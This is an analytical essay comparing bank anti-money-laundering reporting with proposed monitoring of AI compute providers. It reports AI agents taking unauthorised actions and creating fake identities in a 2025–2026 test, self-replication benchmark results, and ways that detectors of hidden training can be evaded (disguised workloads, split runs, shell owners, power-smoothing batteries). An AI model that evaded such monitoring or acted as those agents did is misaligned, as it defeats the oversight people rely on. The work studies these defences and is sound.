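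In 2009 Italy gave banks more discretion over what to report. A second Italian study, *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), uses provincial data for 2009 to 2012 and estimates that the amount of evidence banks required before filing a report fell every year. The intelligence unit dismissed 7.5 percent of the laundering reports it analysed in 2008, 20.7 percent in 2009 and 13.1 percent in 2010. The rate fell to 4 percent in 2011, which the study attributes to new computer systems at the unit rather than to better reports.

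The dismissal figures are suggestive, but the estimate of the bar is weak. It is calculated from the number of reports relative to the number of recorded crimes, so it falls whenever reports rise faster than crimes. The study also concludes that banks missed fewer launderers, but it infers this from its theoretical model because no data on missed cases exist. The relationship between the bar and laundering is positive in the study's regression table but negative in its text, so the conclusions about deterrence are hard to rely on.

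Both studies can be right. Inspections may have improved reporting at banks that were filing too little, while the change in the law lowered standards across the country.

### The Dutch exception

The Netherlands gave its banks more discretion in 2005, and reports fell. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) compares the Dutch and American systems. Dutch firms other than money-transfer companies filed 50,631 reports in 2005 and 25,093 in 2007. The Dutch intelligence unit judged 48 percent of the banks' 2007 reports to be truly suspicious. Laundering convictions rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007.

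Unger and van Waarden's explanation is that Dutch banks had little to fear from failing to report. The maximum fine was €150,000, and prosecutors settled three-quarters of the cases themselves for between €175 and €11,250. In the United States, AmSouth Bank had paid $50 million and ABN AMRO $80 million. Dutch officials also worked out the new reporting criteria with the banks' trade association, while American banks mostly dealt with the government through inspections and court cases.

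The comparison supports Takáts, but other changes could have produced the same numbers. In the same year, the Dutch raised one of the automatic reporting limits for banks from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have cut reports even if bankers' judgment had not changed. The intelligence unit could also check reports against police, tax and social security records, so part of the reports' apparent quality came from the government's own data. Some of the people convicted in 2007 must have been under investigation before the reform. Total reports, including those from money-transfer companies, rose to 214,040 in 2007, mainly because two large companies had just become subject to the reporting requirement.

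Dutch prosecutors later became much tougher. ING paid €775 million in 2018 and ABN AMRO €480 million in 2021 to settle cases about poor monitoring. DNB, the Dutch central bank, has since said that banks greatly increased their compliance work and filed far more reports of unusual transactions. Reporting in the Netherlands thus went from low to high as fines did, which makes a purely cultural explanation less convincing. It doesn't show that the additional reports were poor, since the banks had been missing real problems.

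### TD Bank and the opposite failure

The TD Bank case is a challenge to the argument that fines should be lower. In October 2024 TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and agreed to pay about $3.1 billion to the Justice Department, FinCEN and the bank regulators. According to the Justice Department, from January 2018 to April 2024 the bank did not automatically monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. Managers kept the compliance budget flat while the bank grew, and the bank added no new monitoring scenarios from 2014 to late 2022. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and the head of one network gave bank employees gift cards.

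This bank resembles the one in Takáts's model that decides not to monitor because its expected fine is too small. It saves the cost of monitoring each transfer and has no signals to report. The final penalty was enormous, but it came ten years after the problems began. A manager who thought in 2016 that nobody would notice could have treated even a very large fine as a small risk.

This suggests that frequent inspections may matter more than the size of the largest fine. In Italy, inspections raised reporting when some disciplinary action followed, although the study could not separate the effect of a letter of reprimand from that of a fine. A rare penalty as large as TD's $3.1 billion may do too little to deter banks that expect to escape it, and may scare more nervous banks into filing too many reports. Nobody has shown that TD's penalty caused such over-reporting. SAR filings rose by 8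 percent in 2025, but they had been rising for years.

Regulators have continued to impose large penalties. In August 2026, FinCEN fined the brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest such penalty against a broker-dealer. In October, Bank of America admitted in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) that it had violated the Bank Secrecy Act. *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine* (Meizlish, 2026), an analysis for a Washington think tank, calls the US financial system a major hub for illicit finance.

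### Banks seldom learn whether they were right

A bank that files a suspicious activity report usually hears nothing back, and it can't tell from the silence whether its suspicion was right. At the large American banks that kept count, law enforcement contacted them about a median of 4 percent of their reports.

Without feedback, a bank can't easily improve its judgment. In the simple version of the model, if feedback raised the accuracy of the bank's signal from 90 to 95 percent, the range of useful fines would widen from $6,000–$446,000 to about $3,100–$941,000. The government would then do less damage if it set the fine too low or too high.

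FinCEN does give banks some general feedback. In September 2026, for example, it published an analysis of 33,904 reports on suspected cryptocurrency investment scams and an alert describing the scams, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). A bank can learn from these what kind of activity to look for, but not whether its report on the furniture importer was any good.

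Secrecy removes another source of correction, since the importer can't contest the report. It also means a needless report does the bank little harm, because a customer who never hears about it won't complain or move to another bank, and the law protects the bank if the customer does find out and sues. There are good reasons for these rules, since a launderer who learned of a report could quickly empty the account. But they leave a bank that could be fined for missing a report with little reason to file fewer.

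Banks may also have been more secretive than the law requires. In September 2026, the regulators reminded banks that they can't reveal a SAR but may discuss the transactions behind it. A bank may ask a customer where money came from, or say that it has restricted an account because of suspected fraud. Asking such a question could save the customer and the police a lot of trouble.

### The American reforms

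The October 2025 guidance, which freed banks from a separate review after every SAR, also addressed one of the most common defensive reports. A bank does not have to file a SAR merely because a customer's cash transactions come close to $10,000, without some reason to suspect the customer was trying to avoid a currency transaction report. The guidance did not change the law, so its effect depends on whether banks believe examiners will follow it.

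The proposed rule of April 2026 is more ambitious. Banks would have to build FinCEN's priorities into their risk assessments, and regulators would judge a program more by whether it works. The Federal Reserve did not join the other agencies in April but published a matching proposal in July. Under its version, regulators would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures instead of "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. Morrison Foerster still described these as proposals in late October. In November FinCEN added a proposal on customer checks, which FDIC (2026) welcomed as giving banks more flexibility. The public has 60 days from the November proposal's publication to comment.

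In the model's terms, the April proposal would lower the expected fine for missing one launderer but keep it high for a bank that hardly monitors. That is close to what Takáts recommends, and the proposal would still have caught TD Bank.

It is hard to measure whether a program works because the government lacks reliable data on what happens to reports. K2 Integrity makes the serious criticism that the proposal won't make agencies more open about how they use the data. An examiner who can't tell which reports helped may go back to counting them, and a bank that expects this will keep filing defensively.

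Others think the United States is already too lenient. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF 2026) assessed the American system as it stood in March 2026. Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, reports that the task force and two other international bodies found that the country falls short in fighting money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation. The assessment predates the April proposal, but it will make it harder to argue that banks need less pressure. In August FinCEN also made permanent its decision to exempt American companies from reporting their owners, which leaves banks with one less way to check what customers tell them.

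### What would a compute provider be fined for?

A cloud company could skip an identity check, fail to report a customer who crossed the compute threshold, or miss a dangerous workload. An inspector can find the first two failures in the company's records. Fines for those failures give the company no reason to report customers it doesn't have to, because it knows exactly what the rules require. Most of the "high-risk" profile in Egan and Heim's scheme is just as clear, but "strong ties" to a country of concern is vague enough that a company might report some customers just to be safe.

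A compute provider has to guess what a customer's chips are doing. If the law fines the provider for missing a dangerous workload but not for reporting a harmless one, the provider has the same reason as a bank to report when in doubt.

The November 2026 export rule requires licences for supplying certain customers, so a cautious data centre would probably turn doubtful customers away instead of reporting them. Banks do much the same when they close the accounts of money services businesses. This may be acceptable for an export rule, but a rogue AI that a careful provider turns away can apply to a careless one, and the government may never hear about it.

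### When a miss could be a catastrophe

A bank that misses a launderer will probably never hear about it, but a provider that rented chips to an AI that went on to cause a disaster would be in the news the same day. For compute providers, the chance that somebody uncovers a missed case (I in the model) could therefore be close to 100 percent. If the other numbers from the simple version stay the same, the fine at which a company starts reporting everything would fall from $446,000 to $44,600.

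Rogue AIs would presumably be much rarer than launderers, though, so a given fine would lead to fewer reports. Suppose one monitored customer in 100,000 is a rogue AI, the signal is again right 90 percent of the time, a report costs $50, and every missed case comes to light. The provider would then report no one if the fine was below about $556,000, only alarming customers if it was between that and about $45 million, and everyone if it was higher.

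Legislators are unlikely to choose a modest fine for a catastrophe. TD Bank paid about $3.1 billion for failing to stop ordinary criminals. A compute provider would also face lawsuits and lose business. Takáts advises lowering fines as the harm grows, but legislators would find that very hard to do here, and in 2001 Congress did the opposite. Small providers are a partial exception, because raising a fine beyond everything a provider owns doesn't deter it any further.

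Reporting everyone also does less harm when there are few customers to report. If the duty to report covered only a handful of very large customers, an office with enough experts could read every report. Reporting everyone would do more harm if the duty extended to every small account, where a rogue AI without much money might be.

### Customers too valuable to report

The $50 cost of a report covers only staff time. Angering a customer might hurt a cloud company more. Banks can rely on secrecy, but a customer that rents thousands of chips from a single company could probably guess who had reported it when officials called. Banks are also legally protected from being sued over a report, and the proposals don't give cloud companies that protection.

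Suppose a customer spends $50 million on compute, roughly what GPT-4 cost to train, and the provider keeps $10 million of this as profit. If a report makes it 5 percentage points more likely that the customer takes its next project of this size elsewhere, the expected cost is

0.05 × $10 million = $500,000.

With the probabilities from the original illustration, the fine would then have to exceed $60 million for the provider to report even an alarming signal. For a small customer, it would only have to exceed $6,000. A $1 million fine would therefore lead the same provider to report all of its small customers and none of its large ones.

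This is an exaggeration, since a provider also has to consider its reputation and its employees' consciences, and some employees would speak out. But the direction of the incentive seems right, and investment strengthens it. A damaging report on Anthropic would cost Amazon some rent and reduce the value of its stake in Anthropic. A company that trains AI in its own data centre is both provider and customer, so it would have to report itself.

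A regulator could treat the largest customers and small customers differently. For the largest, the safest rule is one that leaves the provider nothing to decide, such as an automatic report at a fixed amount of compute, with a fine for failing to file. A customer has less reason to resent a report that every provider must file on every customer of its size. For small customers, where reporting depends more on the provider's suspicion, the Italian results support regular inspections, with some disciplinary action when a provider falls short. Whoever receives the reports should also grade them and send the grades back to the provider, which mostly doesn't happen in banking.

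## Can splitting an activity across firms be detected?

When the reporting threshold is fixed, customers know how much they can transact without triggering a report. In October 1988, a gambler named Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check. It lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so Ratzlaf bought several checks, each from a different bank and for less than $10,000.

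### Why splitting became a crime

The Bank Secrecy Act required banks, not customers, to file reports, and a bank that took in $9,500 had nothing to report. Courts in the early and mid-1980s therefore disagreed about whether a person who split a deposit had broken any law. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, known as structuring, even when the money is lawful. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned Ratzlaf's conviction because the government had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, so prosecutors now have to prove only that the customer was trying to avoid the report.

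A bank can fairly easily notice a customer splitting cash transactions within that bank, because it adds them up, but its total leaves out transactions at other banks. Each of Ratzlaf's banks saw one purchase below the limit and had no duty to find out about the others. A cash purchase that small produces no currency transaction report (CTR), so a central database of CTRs would not have contained it. Somebody could have connected the purchases only if at least one bank had thought the purchase there was odd enough to report.

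Nobody knows how often splitting is caught. Financial institutions report 900,000 or more suspected cases each year, but these are only the ones they noticed, and splitting that succeeds may leave no report.

A temporary order requires money services businesses in certain Texas and New Mexico zip codes along the Mexican border to file CTRs on cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000, below the usual limit. Morrison Foerster reports that FinCEN renewed the order in September 2026 and that it runs until 1 March 2027. The order should reveal some of the transactions that people keep just under $10,000, but the zip codes are public, so some of those transactions have probably moved elsewhere.

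Congress may push the national limit up instead. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports that FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, said the Treasury might raise it. Fewer people would then have a reason to split transactions. But at the inflation-adjusted figure of about $73,000, somebody with $100,000 in cash could avoid a report with two transactions instead of ten. Deliberate evasion would be easier, and it would be harder to spot because two deposits look much less like a pattern than ten. Anthony points out that the government has published no data showing that $10,000 is the best amount for catching criminals.

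### Hidden owners

Somebody can add up the parts of a split activity only if they know that the parts belong together. If a person deposits cash at five banks under one name, the name links the deposits, but if the person uses five companies with different names, somebody has to find out who owns the companies to make the link.

Firms that set up companies for customers are supposed to ask those customers for identification. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether they do for the 2012 study *Global Shell Games*, posing as customers and sending more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 such firms in 182 countries. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for certified identification, and in 22 percent it asked for no photo identification at all. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. The study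 is old, and it measures only the first exchange of emails, so some firms may have asked for documents later. Still, it shows that a bank or a cloud company might learn little from a certificate of incorporation about the people behind a customer.

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to make anonymous shell companies harder to misuse, according to the law firm Sidley's *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement*. Egan and Heim had counted on the Act's ownership reporting.

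The permanent exemption for American companies took effect on 14 August 2026, and FinCEN will also delete what Americans have already submitted, according to U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still report, but only their foreign owners. The Treasury argues that the requirement burdened millions of honest small businesses, and it surely did fall mostly on them, but a shell company looks like one until somebody learns who owns it.

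Another law firm, Butler Snow, cautions in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* that this may not be the end of reporting for American companies. The act remains law, but a later government that revived the duty would have to collect the deleted information again.

For now, banks and compute providers can't check what an American company says about its owners against a federal record. If three companies rented chips from three providers and each named a different owner, no provider could easily discover that one person controlled all three.

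### What banks learn from one another

Section 314(b) of the Patriot Act lets registered financial firms share information with each other about possible money laundering or terrorism. FinCEN counted more than 7,200 registered firms in fiscal 2025. Over 1,690 firms mentioned such an exchange in at least one suspicious activity report (SAR), and about 65,480 SARs mentioned one. That is

65,480 / 4,800,000 = 1.4 percent

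of the year's SARs.

The figure leaves out exchanges that cleared a customer, because those produce no SAR. It also doesn't show whether the 65,480 reports were better than the rest. But it suggests that most banks decide on most reports alone.

More exchanges between banks might not have helped with Ratzlaf. A bank normally contacts another bank only once it suspects somebody, and a well-split transaction gives none of the banks a reason to call. To catch it, somebody has to combine the payments before looking for suspicious patterns.

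In 2020, five Dutch banks founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands, one of the few live tests of joint monitoring. It combined payment data from their business customers, with the names concealed. The banks began winding it down in 2024 because new European rules would restrict most such sharing to higher-risk customers.

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, has run experiments on artificial data. Its Project Aurora (2023) found that analysing payments across institutions and borders could detect up to three times as many complex laundering schemes as rules applied inside each bank, with up to 80 percent fewer false positives. Project Hertha (2025), run with the Bank of England, gave banks extra alerts based on the data a payment system's operator can see. With these alerts, banks found 12 percent more illicit accounts than they would have alone,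 and 26 percent more when the criminal pattern was new.

The threefold and 12 percent figures come from different comparisons. Aurora combined the data and replaced simple rules with better software at the same time, so pooling explains only part of its threefold figure. Hertha's 12 percent is probably closer to what pooling adds for a bank that already has good software. Hertha's higher figure for new patterns makes sense, since a bank that doesn't know what to look for gains more from a wider view.

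With artificial data, the researchers know every account used for laundering, which no real bank does, so they can count the ones that detection misses. The drawback is that the simulated launderers behave as the programmers imagined they would.

### Splitting a training run between cloud companies

The equivalent with computing power is compute structuring, in which a developer divides a training run so that each part stays below a threshold. The state has an advantage here because it has fewer companies to monitor than in banking. More than 12,000 American institutions filed suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2019, but few companies can host a large training run because a data centre with tens of thousands of chips is so expensive to build.

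Heim and colleagues name nine leading "hyperscalers", the largest operators of data centres, and treat this concentration as a reason to regulate through them. Anyone splitting a very large run would have to place big pieces with a few companies, which could share information. Fewer than nine would be available to do so, however, because three (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance) are Chinese and unlikely to report to an American office, and Meta builds data centres mostly for its own use.

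Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, turn the idea into a method. It rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs.
- They can measure operations, network speeds and data traffic without reading the customer's data.
- They know who their customers are.
- They report large workloads to one another or to a central office.
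- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

Each provider first sorts its workloads by comparing three quantities with fixed limits: the total number of operations, the operations per second, and the speed of the links between machines. A workload above all three limits is classed as training, and a workload above only some of them is classed as "potentially training". If the customer declares that it is training a model, the provider accepts the declaration without checking it.

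The next step is to add up all the jobs a customer runs that might be training. The method combines jobs that ran one after another and jobs that ran side by side while exchanging a lot of data. If the total or the combined speed is too high, somebody inspects the customer.

The sorting limit is deliberately much lower than the legal threshold. For a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴. A developer would have to split a run of 10²⁶ operations into at least 100 pieces to stay within that limit. If the developer used nine providers, at least one would host 12 or more pieces.

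The limit on speed is even harder to avoid. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that nobody below it could train a leading model in less than three or four years, by which time they expect the model to be out of date. For 10²⁶ operations in three years, that would be

10²⁶ / (3 × 365 × 86,400) = about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second,

or about 2,600 chips at the speed assumed earlier. A customer whose possible training jobs together used more than that would face an inspection, however it arranged them.

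Seferis and Fist argue for the method but did not test it on real workloads. The table lists their arguments, with one further case in the last row.

| Kind of splitting | What would reveal it | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs run one after another | Their combined size or speed | Providers share their records |
| Jobs run side by side | The data they exchange | The parts need frequent updates from each other |
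| Training disguised as other work | Added activity can't bring the workload below the limits | Inspectors can check many innocent customers |
| Jobs run by several companies | The companies' common owner | Somebody has reliable ownership records |

The last row shows a serious gap. The method adds up each customer's workloads separately, and the identity checks that Seferis and Fist describe cover names, billing addresses, payment cards and internet addresses, but not owners. If the workloads are split among companies that are separate on paper, nobody adds them together. The method therefore needs much the same ownership information that FinCEN has just stopped collecting from American companies.

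False alarms are another problem. Seferis and Fist prefer unnecessary inspections to missed training runs, and they expect the burden to be tolerable because few companies can afford to train a leading model. But 1,000 chips can perform 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days, and plenty of companies that will never train a leading model could rent that many chips for a month.

A provider could reduce false alarms by identifying more precisely what its chips are doing, but this gives customers more room to deceive it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that the whole defence fails if the provider can't recognise training on its own machines. Their detector was right 98.2 percent of the time overall, but only 43 to 87 percent of the time on the hardest disguised workloads. If providers recognised only 43 percent of the compute in a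 split run, a run more than twice the legal threshold could appear to the central office to be below it.

This doesn't refute the table's claim about disguises, which concerns crude limits on size and speed. A regulator can use crude limits, which are hard to evade but lead it to inspect many innocent customers, or finer ones, which produce fewer alarms but are easier to evade. The sensible compromise seems to be to use the crude limits to choose whom to question and the finer detector to help decide whom to inspect.

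### Training on scattered hardware

Splitting a training run into parallel parts used to be impractical because the parts had to exchange huge amounts of data after every small step. Newer training methods let each part work alone for longer and send much less data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods: distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates machines at several sites, and decentralised training, in which many people contribute machines and nobody is in charge.

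Large AI companies already use several data centres for a single model, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. One of Seferis and Fist's signals of a suspicious training job is that it exchanges data with the outside world, but this signal is weaker because more and more legitimate jobs will do the same. Kryś and colleagues expect side-by-side splitting to be hard to detect unless providers share information.

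Some planned networks for decentralised training would let a new machine join without anyone's approval, so no company could check a customer or cut one off. When Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025, decentralised projects had trained models with around 10 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

Seferis and Fist doubted that such methods would work at the largest scale, because the experiments they cite used four sites with eight chips each. Since then, a 72-billion-parameter model has been trained this way with 4.8 × 10²³ operations, according to Rahman (2026) in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. Rahman simulates a rich developer who has up to two years and uses only clusters that are connected by ordinary internet links and are too small to require registration under the strictest published proposal.

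| Threshold | Operations | Hardware cost to exceed it | Compute an efficient single site would need for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed international agreement | 10²⁴ | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Rahman concludes that distributed training can defeat every existing or proposed threshold. The simulation supports this in the narrow sense that distributed training can exceed each threshold. The last column is more reassuring. At the highest threshold, the developer would spend $3.8 billion on hardware and get a model about as good as one trained with a fifth of the compute in one place, which is roughly GPT-4's level. A state might pay this much to avoid detection, but hardly anyone else would.

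The penalty is small at the lower thresholds, which a cautious government might choose. The figures are uncertain in both directions. Rahman's estimates of lost efficiency come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and the simulation extends them to as many as 250 times more copies. Better methods would reduce the penalty. But the simulation also assumes that the developer has enough fresh training data and that nobody informs on the project for two years.

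Rahman considers limits on internet speed and monitoring of internet traffic largely useless against this. The more promising measures are a register of chips, rewards for whistleblowers, limits on the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters, and ordinary detective work. Most of these track hardware or people, so nobody has to recognise a training run from the outside.

Electricity use could also reveal hidden clusters. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, writes that even the smallest cluster in these scenarios, with 16 chips, draws about as much power as 20 American households, day and night. Most businesses use much less power when they close, and in one sample of larger buildings, only 0.8 percent had such a steady load. Parshall finds that a cluster on its own meter would almost always stand out, while one that shares a meter with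 a big business would not. Finding clusters that share a meter would take physical inspections, in many scenarios around 30,000 a year, about as many as the US workplace safety regulator already carries out.

Splitting works against a threshold, but it gives inspectors more chances. Suppose inspectors visit a random share p of all the places that could hide a cluster and always recognise one when they see it. If a project has n sites, the chance of finding at least one is

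1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site, inspectors would have to visit 95 percent of the possible places if the project had one site, 26 percent if it had ten, and 3 percent if it had 100. But finding one site would not necessarily expose the others, and Rahman warns that a regulator might struggle to prove that a small cluster belonged to a larger run.

Power companies have caught hidden users on this scale before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at some 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site used about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The power company reduced the theft by more than 80 percent. This is encouraging, but stolen power shows up as a gap between what the company supplies and what it bills, and a secret cluster that pays its electricity bill would leave no such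 gap. Parshall sets aside power generated off the grid and the privacy questions that would arise if the state searched meter data for unusual customers.

### Could an AI open the accounts?

Buying hardware and installing it at many sites takes people, so a rogue AI would find it easier to rent computing power. Renting would require accounts, and whoever opens an account may have to prove their identity.

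The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, measured the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. Given ten attempts at each task, the best of seven models succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. Models were good at using cloud companies' websites and renting suitable machines. None fooled a simple identity check that asked for a photograph and an identity document. The institute did not expect this to last, because image generators had already improved before it published the results.

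It was probably right. Models' success rate on the UK AI Security Institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, a summary of the same findings, mentions growing success at passing identity checks but gives no figure. The tests used simplified environments, and the institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes results from the third quarter of 2025, in which models did best at obtaining money and compute and worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

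AI agents later behaved similarly outside a simulation. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. In the most serious case, an agent created fake online identities while trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. Deceiving volunteers online is easier than passing a formal check of documents, so we can't infer from this how today's models would do at a cloud company. But after this incident, the failures of 2025 are a poor reason to rely on document checks alone.

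An AI would also keep track of hundreds of small accounts more easily than a person would. If it used them to run copies of itself instead of training a successor, the copies would not have to exchange much data, so Seferis and Fist's test for jobs run side by side would not detect them. The provider would have to connect the accounts through whoever paid for or controlled them.

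## Is computing power easier to monitor than money?

A bank payment changes two account balances but doesn't show what the money is for. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks. At Parshall's figure of about 26 kilowatts for 16 chips, the 10,000 chips in the earlier training example would draw about 16 megawatts, roughly what 13,500 American households use.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why regulators like compute as a target. Large training runs use so much electricity that they are hard to conceal, sellers can refuse to supply advanced chips, and anyone with the usage records can count the operations. Money is just as easy to count, but money in a bank has no physical bulk, and a launderer refused by every bank can still use cash.

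### Few factories, few customers

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the number of factories needed to make AI chips at under 20. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, partly because more than 80 percent of the power used by data centres at the time was unrelated to AI. Money has no such bottleneck. A central bank knows how many notes it has printed but not who holds them, and thousands of banks can open an account. However, Ansari warns that the period in which chip manufacturing is concentrated enough for this kind of control is getting shorter.

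The largest cloud customers are also few. A monitor that wrongly flags 2 percent of innocent customers would produce one false alarm among 50 large cloud customers, compared with 1,998 at the bank in the earlier example. An official could phone that one customer. This helps only with the largest customers, and a cautious rogue AI would probably rent as a small customer.

AI chips also have fewer uses than money. They mostly train models, run them, simulate physical systems, render images or mine cryptocurrency. A payment for cocaine can look exactly like a payment for chairs, but training a model may look different from running one.

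### How well can a monitor recognise training?

To train a model, a chip first computes the model's predictions for a batch of text. It then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the first step, and updates the parameters. Running a finished model involves only the first step. When thousands of chips train together, they pause about once a second to exchange results, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls regularly.

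In 2026 researchers looked for these traces inside the chip, on its power cable, at the building's meter and out on the electricity grid.

Rahman and Tajdari used readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, such as temperature, power and memory use. They recorded 1,404 real runs on nine models of chip. Their detector caught 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work. About 97 percent of its alarms were correct, compared with 4 percent for a bank. The comparison favors the detector because training was not rare in this test, making up 62 percent of the recorded runs.

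They then played both sides for five rounds, inventing disguises and retraining the detector after each round.

| Round | New disguises | Caught by the existing detector | Caught after retraining on other disguises only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Varying how busy the chip is | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with ordinary use of a model | 48–57% | 87–100% |
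| 4 | Combining tricks, spreading work over several chips | 71–100% | 98–100% |
| 5 | Exploiting the detector's inner workings | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The detector often missed runs that used a new disguise, but caught all of them once the researchers had trained it on that disguise. The last column is the better guide to real use, because an evader would presumably try something new. Training spread over several chips was the hardest to hide, with at least 99.6 percent caught. That is encouraging because any large run needs many chips, but the tests never used more than eight at a time.

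All of this assumes that the readings are genuine. A customer who rents chips normally can't alter the readings, but a company that owns its chips could report false readings.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their detector distinguished between training, ordinary use of a model, and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models not in its training data.

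Another 680 recordings covered training disguised in four ways. For three of these, a detector trained on the other disguises caught at least 99 percent of the runs. The fourth disguise was to train only a small set of added parameters, in short bursts between long stretches of ordinary use, and the detector caught between 48 and 88 percent of those runs. Adding a rule that flags a brief dip in power while the parameters update raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

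These measurements are real, but they come from one chip. Gargiulo and Kulp also arranged the recordings so that each training recording contained at least one complete update. A run that updated its parameters only once a minute would usually show no dip in five seconds, so an inspector would need to record for longer. The inspector would also need access to the machine and probably have to stay on site.

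One meter on a building's power supply would be much less trouble than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tried to detect the once-a-second rhythm of training from the building's power supply. The rhythm drifts, for example when a chip overheats and all the others have to wait for it, so they used a method from sonar and astronomy for tracking a drifting signal. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs within five minutes, provided the operator did not try to hide them.

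In April, Ansari noted that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues have since estimated one, but from simulated data, because the owners of large data centres keep their measurements private. They based the simulated training on published measurements but designed the simulated everyday use of models themselves, and the false-alarm rate depends on that design. Lawful work that uses power in a similar pattern to training, such as running a model over a huge batch of documents, could also set off the alarm.

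They simulated eight ways of hiding training. Random pauses concealed training in at most 24 percent of the five-minute windows and made training take about 2.6 times as long. Varying the amount of work between updates, in its strongest form, hid training in 73 percent of the windows without slowing the chips, but the model learned less from each piece of text. When the researchers trained a tiny model this way on a real chip, they needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same quality. It is unknown whether a large model would need the same proportion of extra compute.

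The monitor catches more runs when it watches for longer. Over a full day, it flagged 87 percent of the runs that used this strongest disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. Watching for more than a day would not catch most of the others, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence did not build up over time.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, while the smart meters at most American businesses record every 15 minutes or every hour. An operator could also install a large battery that charges during the pauses and evens out the power draw. Some data centres may want such batteries anyway to protect the grid, so owning one would not prove that an operator meant to hide anything. An inspector could then place the meter between the battery and the chips.

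Parshall's grid study examines how to find undeclared data centres. It uses real data on buildings and meters but relies on a calculated power draw for the hidden cluster, and nobody has tested the method on a real one. On the Caltech campus, ordinary equipment caused daytime jumps of 30 to 53 kilowatts on one large meter, more than the 26 kilowatts a 16-chip cluster would draw. At night, the cluster would stand out at seven or eight times the background noise. With meters at several levels of the network, it would also stand out during the day. Neither approach would reveal a cluster that shares a large business's meter.

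Scher and Thiergart are much more pessimistic. They think even a site with 5,000 chips, drawing about six megawatts, would be too small to find by its power use. They disagree with Parshall mostly because they have a different kind of evader in mind, a foreign state that could supply its own power and keep inspectors away from its meters. Parshall assumes a government that can read and trust the meters in its own country. Parshall's assumption is more relevant to a domestic law.

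The most encouraging result in these studies is probably that the disguises that worked best against the detectors all wasted a good deal of computing time or made the model learn more slowly. Bank monitoring, by contrast, doesn't seem to make disguise expensive, since drug cartels can launder money for unusually low fees.

### A rogue AI's training run looks like anyone else's

Even a perfect detector of training would not detect a rogue AI, because power draw shows what the chips are doing but not who controls them or why. A company training a model to read X-rays and an AI training its own successor would produce the same pattern of power draw. To tell the two customers apart, a cloud company would have to check their identities and ask them questions.

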